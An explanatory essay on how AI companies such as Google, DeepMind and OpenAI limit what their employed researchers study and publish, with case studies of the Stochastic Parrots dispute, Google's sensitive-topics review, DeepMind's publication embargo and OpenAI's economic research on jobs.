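# What researchers employed by AI companies may not study or publish, and what the public does not learn as a result

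## How an employer can limit what its researchers study and publish

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, employ many of the people best placed to find out how AI affects jobs, users and safety. They also decide what those people work on, which data they see and which papers they can publish. Most of this is ordinary, and researchers at a bank or a car maker work under similar terms. But outsiders often can't do the same research on AI, so when a company stops a study, nobody else may be able to run it.

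The researchers include machine-learning scientists who build and test the models, economists who study employment and wages, policy researchers who work on regulation, and child-safety specialists who study what happens to young users. They also include philosophers. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* names Amanda Askell at Anthropic and Iason Gabriel and Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind, and Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) lists others.

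These companies pay well, but the bigger draw for researchers is probably access to data. Normally, only the company that runs an AI product has its usage data, the records of how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. Usage data and the economic impact of models were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This may be partly because the researchers rewrote the questions and added new companies between the two editions, but companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and then stopped.

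Staff can also study models that the public can't use yet, or may never use. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One of them called keeping the models internal a big risk factor "because there's just less information." Access to computing power is also unequal. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "compute divide" that leaves researchers at poorer universities working with older models or restricted free versions.

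### One study, from idea to publication

Suppose an economist at an AI company wants to know whether the chatbot it sells to airlines and banks displaces call-centre workers. The company logs when each customer switched the chatbot on, how many calls it handled, and how many it passed to a human. If she could match those logs to the customers' payrolls, she could compare staffing at firms that adopted the chatbot early with staffing at similar firms that adopted it later. An outsider would struggle to make this comparison.

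If things go smoothly, the paper comes out complete and fairly soon. Otherwise it meets one of four outcomes, or some mix of the last two:

- Never studied: nobody does the research, so there is no result to release or to leak.
- Studied but withheld: the result exists inside the company and the company does not release it. This is a withheld finding.
- Published after changes: the paper appears, but the company has had something cut, softened or reworded.
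- Published late: the paper appears after a delay that the research itself did not need, perhaps too late to affect a decision.

A researcher first needs to get her question onto her team's research agenda, the set of questions for which the company provides money, staff and data. Her manager might say no. Researchers also know to avoid some topics, whether or not anyone has told them to. If she wants to study how many customer calls the company's chatbot handles without a human, the answer could be awkward for the company. The sales team may boast to airlines that the figure is, say, 60%, but in an economics paper the same figure would look like a forecast of layoffs.

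An employer can also prevent a study without refusing it, by not funding it. A manager may find a researcher's question interesting but give her no assistant and no budget for a survey of workers. Research on people is expensive. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them academics, and interviewed 17. One interviewee had fully developed a study of how people interact with AI, at an estimated cost of $300,000, but could not run it after losing a grant. Another put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000. A large AI company can easily afford $300,000, so whether it runs such a study depends on a manager's priorities. If the manager puts a product deadline first, the study doesn't happen, and there may be no record that anyone refused it.

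A company economist who gets funding for her study still needs the call logs, and the people who control them have their own concerns. Customers' contracts may forbid using call records for research, and callers who gave their details to a bank did not expect an economist to read them. A privacy team might offer her monthly totals for all customers combined. These would protect customers and callers but ruin the study, because they would not show when each firm adopted the chatbot.

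A company's lawyers may advise its researchers not to study potential harms. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a review showing that a company knew of a potential harm and failed to respond can help establish negligence in a later lawsuit. An internal study carries a similar risk, because a court may order the company to hand it over. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) recounts allegations by Meta employees that company lawyers advised researchers against gathering sensitive data about children.

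Once a researcher has results, the paper goes to publication review, where the company decides whether it may be released. Reviewers can approve the paper, send it back for changes, delay it or refuse it. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) went through such a review at a software organisation, in what looks like a fairly benign case. An employee interviewed colleagues across 11 teams about their use of AI, at first for internal purposes, and decided to write an academic paper only after collecting the data. The employer reviewed the findings and authorised their release, and the published version omits the names of the company and its products. Readers can't tell whether the review changed anything else. The author concedes that colleagues may have answered differently because the interviewer was also an employee, especially on sensitive subjects like company policy.

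The communications department reviews a paper for the headlines it could produce. A press officer may ask the economist who wrote it to change "displaces" to "reallocates", or to delay publication until after a product launch. Neither request makes the paper false, but the change in wording affects what readers take from it.

### What she may say after leaving

If the economist eventually quits and wants to talk about the study, what she can say will depend on contracts she may have signed years earlier. A nondisclosure agreement forbids her to reveal confidential information, whether or not it reflects badly on the company. If she also agreed to a non-disparagement clause, she may not criticize the company, even using only public facts.

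A researcher who told a conference that the next version of her company's chatbot was brilliant and could handle refunds on its own would break a nondisclosure agreement, despite the praise, because the next version is a secret. If she said instead that the company's published study of call centres was too weak to support its conclusions, she would reveal no secret, since anyone can read the study, but she would break a non-disparagement clause. If she said that the company had found job losses and suppressed the paper, she would break both.

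The U.S. Congress' *Speak Out Act* (2022) defines both nondisclosure and nondisparagement clauses. It describes a nondisparagement clause as a promise "not to make a negative statement about another party" where the statement relates to the contract or the dispute. The Act stops courts from enforcing either clause in sexual harassment and assault disputes if the parties agreed to it before the dispute arose. It does not change the protection of trade secrets, and it would not help a researcher who wanted to publish a paper about call centres.

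People often confuse nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) with non-disparagement agreements. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* has "NDA" in its headline, but the article is about a non-disparagement agreement at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's exit agreements once contained a similar term. The confusion matters because "NDA" makes people think of trade secrets, which companies have an obvious case for protecting. They have a much weaker case for banning criticism that uses only public facts.

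### Self-censorship

A study can also be lost without any rule or reviewer blocking it. The economist may never propose it because she can guess what her manager would say or because she owns shares in the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* describes this problem in interviews that outside reviewers conduct with a company's staff. Employees may hold back when everyone gains from a model's release or a rise in the company's market value, and they may worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. The paper suggests, among other fixes, credibly anonymous interviews and a clear explanation from management of what the agreements cover. The explanation seems especially useful, because cautious employees who are unsure what an agreement covers will withhold even things it allows them to say.

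Enforcement probably makes researchers even more cautious. In October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had violated its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Such a penalty, even if fair, may make colleagues more careful than the rules require. Nobody can count the studies lost this way, because outsiders can't tell whether a researcher avoided a question out of fear or lack of interest.

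### Good reasons to keep things back

Companies have legitimate reasons for restricting research, and the one cited most often is protecting trade secrets. For example, a paper on how a company trained its chatbot to handle refunds would help its rivals. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) raises the same concern about publishing some safety research. Anthropic and OpenAI had this concern when they sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

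Privacy is another reason to restrict publication. Call recordings are full of personal details, and removing names doesn't always protect people. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* warns that small teams and contextual details could still identify them. Some technical detail is dangerous, and a safety researcher who finds a reliable way to get weapons advice out of a model shouldn't publish the method. A mistaken estimate of job losses would mislead the public whether or not the company meant well, so it makes sense for someone to check the numbers first. If a laid-off worker has already sued, the company's lawyers will understandably want no new statements on the subject until the case is over.

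These reasons usually justify only limited restrictions. Trade secrecy is a reason to cut the section on training methods, but usually not the estimate of jobs lost. A lawsuit can justify a delay, and privacy can justify reporting results for large groups instead of individual firms. If a company gives one of these reasons and then withholds the whole paper, that is some evidence of another motive. It isn't proof, because the paper's main finding could be something competitors would find valuable, such as the share of calls that the chatbot handles alone.

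According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), limits on disclosure are sometimes necessary to protect trade secrets and intellectual property, but low transparency makes it harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study AI models. The same decision to withhold material can be necessary to protect a company's secrets and still hinder outside research. To judge such a decision properly, an outsider would have to read the material the company is withholding.

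Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from social media. Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell substantially after the platform banned several key accounts at once. The company had acted during a surge in hate speech around the 2020 protests. Hate speech rose and then fell across all platforms in that period, so some of the drop might have happened without the bans. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also know of no published Facebook research on a measure that failed. They think it more likely that the company published the first attempt that worked than that its first attempt worked, but this is a guess that only the company's internal records could settle.

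### How companies shape the science of their own products

A company practises selective publication when it releases favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones, even if every paper is accurate. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Meta has published work linking Facebook to longer life, recovery from grief and higher voter turnout. They accept that each finding may well be true, but object that the set is incomplete and that companies bury the internal research that would complete it. Technology companies may be more likely than most to discover harm, since their products routinely collect data on users. Their scientists generally work under extensive nondisclosure agreements and need approval to publish.

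A company can also tilt a result through the design of a study. If it uses a looser statistical test for benefits than for harms, it will find more benefits. In a 2010 paper on well-being, Facebook's researchers counted a benefit as statistically significant if chance alone would produce so large an effect less than 10% of the time, which is a lenient test. A later collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump among people who left the platform. The probability of so large an effect by chance was 1.5%, but it rose to 7.6% after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, and they called the result not significant. It would have passed the 2010 test. The stricter test is defensible, because the correction is good practice and standards in social science tightened a lot in those years.

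Other mechanisms work through outside researchers. With selective funding, a company pays academics whose methods or views already suit it and doesn't otherwise interfere, so nobody has to be dishonest. The company can also pay for real research on another cause of a problem linked to its product, as Coca-Cola did with work on obesity and lack of exercise. An AI company could similarly fund studies of how call-centre workers' skills affect their chances of finding new jobs. Such studies would be useful, but they would leave out the effect of the company's chatbot on those workers' jobs.

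Tobacco companies offer a well-documented precedent. In March 1994, lawyers for Philip Morris commissioned a report on cigarette additives from six toxicology experts, who concluded that the ingredients "are not hazardous under the conditions of use." By 1997 the company had joined two toxicology societies so that its scientists could present and publish such results. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* reconstructs these events from documents released through litigation.

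Companies can also make independent work harder. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete all the data they had gathered or pay $42,000 a month. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that when companies do share data, the result can be "performative collaboration", which serves the company's public image more than the research. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for their data. They had already produced several papers when it emerged that the dataset was missing nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. There is no sign that the omission was deliberate, but the researchers had no other data to check the dataset against.

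Nearly all of this evidence concerns social media companies, especially Meta. It seems likely to apply to AI companies too, since they have the same control over usage data, but this has to be shown case by case. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also think the leaks so far probably indicate that much more research has been suppressed. They may be right, though people tend to leak shocking findings. Leaks show that companies withhold some damaging findings, but we can't learn much from them about how many, or about how many unremarkable papers reviewers stopped for mundane reasons.

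One of their proposals, a legal duty to disclose which experiments a company has run, even without the results, would help with this. Medicine already has something similar in its clinical trial registries. They also consider a stronger rule that would require companies to release their internal research after a set period. They worry that some companies would respond by doing less research, so that some studies whose findings are now withheld would not be run at all.

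## Google's review of sensitive topics and its later delays to AI papers

Google researchers have twice complained publicly about the company's publication review. In 2020 Google worried mainly about its reputation, and managers told researchers to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models. By 2025 it worried mainly about competitors, and researchers at Google DeepMind, its AI division, described embargoes on papers and extra approvals. The evidence for the first episode is much better because the emails leaked and the paper came out anyway.

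### The Stochastic Parrots paper

A language model learns to predict words by processing huge amounts of text. By 2020 Google was using one, BERT, in its search engine. That year Timnit Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. They asked whether such models had become too big.

The published version of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) begins with the environment. It cites an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. It adds that the people who suffer first from climate change rarely benefit from large language models. For example, the Maldives may be under water by 2100, and nobody was building a comparable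 model for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

The paper also discusses training data. OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2, an earlier model, from pages linked on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men. The creators of another dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, which probably excluded many pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Datasets this large are impossible for anyone to check, so Bender and colleagues recommend collecting only as much text as a team can document.

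Bender and colleagues also argued that researchers were putting a lot of effort into raising models' scores on tests of understanding, but learning little from this about how to build a machine that understands. Their other argument was that readers tend to assume fluent text has a meaning behind it. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. One of their examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Their claim that models understand nothing has probably aged worst, since models have become far more capable, but Google's stated objections were about energy and bias.

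### The order to withdraw it

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email from Gebru to colleagues and one to staff from Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before starting to write, and had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comment. For two months, those staff only asked for updates. Then she got about two and a half hours' notice of a meeting, where her manager's manager told her to retract the paper by 27 November. She asked who had objected and what she could change. Her manager could read her the feedback from a confidential document, but she was not told who had written it. By her account, she sent a detailed response and was again told to retract the paper.

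Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. A team from several departments then found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". The accounts could both be true, since Gebru could have announced the project months ahead and still entered the finished paper for formal review at the last minute. Dean also wrote that the paper had been approved for submission, so someone at Google had cleared it.

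Some Google staff found the stated reason odd. Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher in Google's Montreal office, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

Both sides agree that Google asked for the withdrawal, as Fortune (2020) reported, but they disagree about how Gebru left. She sent managers a second email, which nobody has published. According to Data Center Dynamics, she says she told them she would not retract the paper without further discussion and would resign after an appropriate time if they refused. Dean says she demanded the names of everyone he had consulted and their exact feedback, and said she would otherwise leave and work on an end date.

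While Gebru was on vacation, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president of engineering, replied that "we are accepting your resignation", according to tweets by Gebru quoted in Screenshot Media's *Leading AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru has been fired from Google*. In the same tweets, reported by VentureBeat, Gebru said that she had not offered to resign and that Google had fired her over an email to colleagues, which Google called "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". In that email, she had urged colleagues to stop writing internal documents about diversity and to think about outside pressure.

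"Fired" seems the better word, since Google ended her job at once and she had wanted to negotiate a date. But she had herself raised the possibility of leaving, and without the second email it is hard to say how firmly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cover the case briefly in their account of industry influence and write that she had refused to retract published work, but the paper was still only a conference submission.

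The published paper lists four names. One is "Shmargaret Shmitchell", which closely resembles Margaret Mitchell's name, with the affiliation "The Aether". According to the acknowledgments, the paper had seven authors, and an employer required some of them to remove their names.

### Testing Google's objections

Dean objected that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but ignored later research showing much greater efficiency. He also said it raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing such bias.

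Dean's word "ignored" looks too strong. MIT Technology Review obtained the 2020 draft and found 128 references, including several on shrinking models, reducing the computation they need and measuring their bias. The published paper cites still more, but the authors revised it in January 2021, after the dispute, so it doesn't show exactly what Google's reviewers saw. Dean's criticism was more justified on bias, because the published paper has a lot on detecting bias and choosing better data, but much less on techniques for making an existing model less biased.

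Google later showed that the paper's most striking number, an estimate of 284 tonnes of emissions, was far too high. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), which Dean co-authored, recalculated it. The estimate was for an automated search in which Google tried 15,000 candidate designs to find a more efficient language model. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that Google tested each design at full size, but Google had used small stand-ins. Correcting for this alone lowers the estimate to 15.2 tonnes.

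The estimate falls again when it is calculated for the chips and data centre Google actually used. The search ran on 200 chips for 6.8 days, at 208 watts each. With 10% added for cooling and other overheads, that is about 7,500 kilowatt-hours, and each kilowatt-hour from the grid in Georgia emitted 0.431 kilograms. The total is 3.2 tonnes, so the old estimate of 284 tonnes was 88 times too high. Google also ran the search only once, and anyone could reuse the resulting design. Bender and colleagues had presented the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training a model.

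Still, the mistake was easy to make. Patterson's co-authors include everyone who wrote Google's original paper on the search, and they concede that the paper scattered the details across several subsections. Their correction appeared in April 2021, about five months after the order to retract. Outsiders could not have done the calculation above without Google's measurements. Gebru and her Google co-authors might have obtained the measurements by asking colleagues, but the reviewers might have done so too and could then have sent her the right number.

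Patterson and colleagues also calculated emissions for five large models, after deducting the clean energy that Google bought locally:

| Model or search | Company | Energy (megawatt-hours) | Emissions (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer search | Google | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| GShard-600B | Google | 24 | 4.3 |
| T5 | Google | 86 | 47 |
| Switch Transformer | Google | 179 | 59 |
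| Meena | Google | 232 | 96 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 1,287 | 552 |

For comparison, a passenger jet emits about 180 tonnes flying from San Francisco to New York and back. Training Google's four models took less than 0.005% of the energy the company used in 2019, which supports Dean. However, training GPT-3 emitted nearly twice as much as the mistaken estimate, so the trend Bender and colleagues described was real, although their example was wrong. These figures cover only training. Patterson and colleagues note that most companies use more energy on running models for users than on training them, and cite an estimate from the chipmaker NVIDIA that running models makes up 80–90% of the work.

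Another Google paper, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), makes the efficiency case more strongly. It estimates that better models, better chips and cleaner electricity could cut carbon emissions from training 747-fold over four years. But the comparison is with training the original Transformer, a small language model from 2017. By Patterson and colleagues' figures, GPT-3 took almost 20,000 times as much computation to train.

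Like Bender and colleagues, Patterson and colleagues want researchers to publish the energy use and emissions of large models. They also credit Bender and colleagues with raising "several legitimate issues". A referee could reasonably have raised Dean's objections, and Bender and colleagues could have dealt with them in a few paragraphs. The objections don't explain why Google wanted the whole paper withdrawn.

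### The "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru's departure, Reuters reported that Google had tightened its review of other papers too. The report, which Insurance Journal ran as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), drew on internal webpages, correspondence and interviews. Google already checked papers for problems such as trade secrets. The new policy, which three employees said began in June 2020, also required researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain topics.

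Google listed dozens of sensitive topics. Some obviously called for care, such as face analysis, or software that sorts people by race, gender or political affiliation. Others were China, Iran, Israel, religion, COVID-19, the oil industry, insurance, home security, location data, telecoms and self-driving vehicles. The list also included systems that recommend content, as YouTube's does, and any study of bias in Google's own services. Researchers could still study these topics after consulting, so none was formally closed. But the consultation came before the research, when it is easiest to choose a different question.

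Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. In the summer of 2020, a senior manager told researchers who had written a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarization, and mentioned YouTube. The researchers removed every reference to Google products, and the published version says instead that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. It also doesn't credit Google's researchers, for reasons Reuters couldn't establish.

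In another paper, on AI for understanding a foreign language, the authors softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes after reviewers asked them to, according to one source. Readers can still more or less infer the mistakes, because the paper says that the authors used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that they reviewed and fixed inaccurate translations.

A third group had shown that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Getting the paper approved took more than 100 emails. The draft explained how such leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. After review, the authors removed those passages but kept the technical finding. Of the three cases, this one is the easiest to defend, because a company has an obvious reason not to publish its own engineers' opinion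 that its products may be illegal, though readers would have liked to know that opinion.

Google declined to comment on the story. Its website said its scientists had "substantial" freedom, and Dean had said earlier that month that they had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. He also said Google was improving its review process because too many checks can become "cumbersome". Mitchell told Reuters that blocking publication for reasons other than good peer review was "a serious problem of censorship".

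The evidence for these edits is fairly strong, since Reuters saw a draft and heard correspondence, and anyone can read the published papers. It doesn't show how common such edits were, because Reuters described three cases and Dean counted more than 1,000 research projects in total. Reuters also couldn't determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

### DeepMind's embargo

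Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Márquez describes DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing as an attempt to stop helping rivals this way. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times first reported those rules in April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

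Google DeepMind delayed some "strategically sensitive" papers on generative AI by six months, according to the report summarised by Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Researchers also needed several approvals before publishing, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes employees who could publish work that revealed secrets about Gemini, Google's main family of models, only after a delay or not at all.

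Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the scientists also accused DeepMind of holding back comparisons in which Google's models performed worse. A six-month embargo on techniques is an understandable and limited way to keep a lead, but a bad score reveals no secret method. Withholding one would be selective publication, again to protect the company's reputation.

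The scientists also said that DeepMind had held back research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. This is harder to explain as self-interest. Perhaps managers feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing flaws in Gemini.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. This reply doesn't address the claim about comparisons. The scientists' evidence is also limited because they were anonymous and the coverage doesn't identify any paper that the company stopped.

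Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the rules ended an era of openness. She doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, as readily as before. That may be too gloomy, because the embargo reportedly covered generative AI papers that mattered to Google's strategy and might well not have applied to a tool for biologists.

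### Carlini's departure

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack machine-learning systems and make them leak data, made a similar complaint under his own name. He was the lead author of *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, a December 2020 paper that matches Reuters' description of the one that took more than 100 emails. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) announced on 5 March 2025 that he was leaving DeepMind after seven years at Google. The announcement came about four weeks before the Financial Times story, so he wasn't simply repeating it.

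Carlini wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through, regardless of the rules. He blamed DeepMind's leadership and praised his colleagues and immediate managers. He thought that research on security flaws should be open by default, and that scientific papers should have neither the "puff of a PR release" nor the hedging of a legal document. His objection to PR and legal language resembles the complaints of 2020, and suggests that worries about reputation continued after ChatGPT's release.

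He gave no examples. He had explained his complaints in detail to colleagues but saw no "compelling public interest" in publishing them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether DeepMind's reviewers were obstructive or just careful. He was also moving to a competitor, Anthropic, and admitted he had received assurances there that another researcher might not get.

Carlini described Anthropic as holding back research too. As he understood its policy, the company publishes safety and security work, which it counts as research, but keeps private its methods for training the best models and designing products. He planned to stay for a year and said he did not trust any company completely. He was still there in 2026, according to a report linked by Willison (2026) that lists him among the Anthropic staff meeting US officials about export controls on its models.

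### The rules in 2026

Little has since become public about how DeepMind applies its review. In August 2026, Nolan still described the rules as the Financial Times had reported them and repeated DeepMind's reply from the time. It is unclear whether the embargo is still six months or now covers more papers. These rules are separate from the ban on criticism in some DeepMind staff's contracts.

Nolan links the rules to a loss of staff. Zeki Data, a company that tracks researchers' careers, found that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to research-minded staff. That is plausible, but current and former employees also mentioned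 higher pay elsewhere, shares in companies about to go public, poor morale and the shift towards building products. Of those who left in the most recent year, 25% went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta, neither of which publishes all its research.

The Information, a technology news site, reported in October 2025 that Meta had also added a round of review for papers from FAIR, its AI research group, and that this had upset some of the researchers. FAIR, like DeepMind, had attracted scientists partly by letting them publish. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described keeping research private as a general habit of AI companies that slowed the spread of ideas between them.

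### What the public lost

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Bender and colleagues, appeared at a conference in March 2021 despite Google's attempt in 2020 to keep it from the public. An undated count on its publisher's site lists 493 citations and 216,683 downloads, and the dispute probably attracted many of those readers. The published paper left out the names of some of its authors. It also lacked a correct figure for the search, though Google had the data to supply one before publication.

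The sensitive-topics review did more damage to what people could read, although each known change was small. Readers of the recommendation paper did not learn that its authors had YouTube in mind or were worried about polarization. Readers of the paper on leaked training data learned of the discovery but not what the authors thought of the legal risks. Bender feared a "chilling effect" on later work, and requiring researchers to consult the public relations team before they begin could well have one. If it did, Reuters could not have found the missing studies by comparing drafts, because studies that were never started have no drafts.

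The losses from DeepMind's rules are harder to identify. Other researchers may spend a six-month delay rediscovering a technique or building on a worse one. Withheld comparisons matter more for models that Google hasn't released, because outsiders can't run their own tests on them. A short delay in disclosing a security flaw can protect users while engineers fix it, but a long one leaves them relying on a system without knowing its weaknesses. How often any of this happened would depend on which papers DeepMind held and for how long. Carlini presumably knows of some, but he hasn't shared the details.

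## OpenAI's research on jobs and the economy

OpenAI employs a team of economists to study how AI affects work. In December 2025, people familiar with the team told the magazine WIRED that the company had become reluctant to publish bad news about the economy. The team has published a lot since then, including an estimate that 18% of American jobs face a relatively high risk of automation in the short term. But much of its evidence is ChatGPT usage data, which can't show whether an employer is about to replace a worker.

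### "GPTs are GPTs"

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, researchers including Tyna Eloundou and Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI and Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania published the paper "GPTs are GPTs". The title means that generative pre-trained transformers, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose technologies, like the steam engine.

"GPTs are GPTs" used the list of tasks for each occupation in O*NET, a US government database. It counted a task as "exposed" if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs without making the result worse. It estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% at least half.

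A job can be exposed without being lost. A paralegal who summarizes documents all day is highly exposed whether her firm dismisses her, gives her more documents, or cuts its prices and wins more clients. The paper didn't forecast which of these would happen, or when. Even so, 80% was an awkward figure for a company to publish about its own product, and OpenAI's economists were still using the exposure measure in 2026.

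### Brundage's reasons for leaving

Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and later advised its executives on whether the company and the world were ready for far more capable AI. Mishkin led the company's economists, who were part of Brundage's team until shortly before he left in October 2024. They then moved under Ronnie Chatterji, a Duke University professor and OpenAI's first chief economist. When OpenAI announced his appointment, it said he would lead research into economic growth, job creation and longer-term trends in the labour market. Those trends could include job losses, but the announcement didn't mention them.

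In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage accepted that a company may reasonably limit what its staff publish. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, though he hadn't always agreed with the company's position on publication review. He objected to the amount of review, writing that for him "the constraints have become too much." OpenAI had become so prominent, and people were checking its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about.

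This describes a growing burden on research, not a ban on a topic. It was only one of his reasons, and he couldn't say which mattered most. He wanted more time for his own research, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from researchers with a financial interest in the industry. He also complained that people often dismiss company insiders' warnings about the speed of AI progress as hype. His post is weak evidence that OpenAI was suppressing findings about jobs. It is better evidence that the public was missing some policy research because of review, since he had helped write the rules and made the complaint under his own name.

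### What WIRED reported

Four anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from the economics team. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* lists data on the jobs AI might replace among the findings at issue.

One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. WIRED learned of the message from its sources, and the public has only a few words of it. Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED. *Tom Cunningham*, his staff page at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, says he worked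 on OpenAI's economics team and co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, but it doesn't say why he left.

The evidence for the company's side is firmer. WIRED obtained a memo that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent to staff after Cunningham left. Kwon wrote that he didn't want OpenAI to avoid hard subjects, but that because it also releases AI, it should take responsibility for the results and "build the solutions" as well as point out problems. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team studied possible disruption as well as benefits. The spokesperson's statement doesn't answer the allegation, because a team can grow while its managers hold back particular papers.

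OpenAI's 2025 publications are consistent with the complaint. When it announced a productivity analysis, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had saved teachers nearly six hours a week and state workers in Pennsylvania 95 minutes a day on rote tasks. In October, Nextgov's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025) covered another of the team's papers, which Chatterji hoped would be useful to elected officials. Selective publication would produce a record like this, but so would a team that had honestly found mostly good news so far. The two explanations can't be told apart without the unpublished drafts, and nobody seems to have named a paper that OpenAI stopped.

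### The 18% estimate

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), the team's main report on job losses, came out in April 2026. It argues that exposure is "too blunt" a measure and adds two questions. The first is whether the work needs a human, for example because the law requires a licensed person to sign, or because somebody has to be there to lift a patient. The second is whether customers would buy much more of the service if AI made it cheaper. If they would, an occupation could grow even though each worker gets more done.

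A job is at higher risk only if AI could do much of it, it doesn't need a human, and demand is unlikely to grow enough to make up the difference. In its summary of the report, OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), the company gives data-entry clerks, telemarketers and proofreaders as likely examples. Richmond then compared the groups with ChatGPT usage in the second half of 2025 and with official unemployment figures:

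| Group | Share of US jobs | Work time exposed to AI | Exposed work time matched by ChatGPT use | Change in unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | +0.3 points |
| Will reorganize, perhaps with fewer workers | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | +0.3 points |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | +0.3 points |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | +0.6 points |

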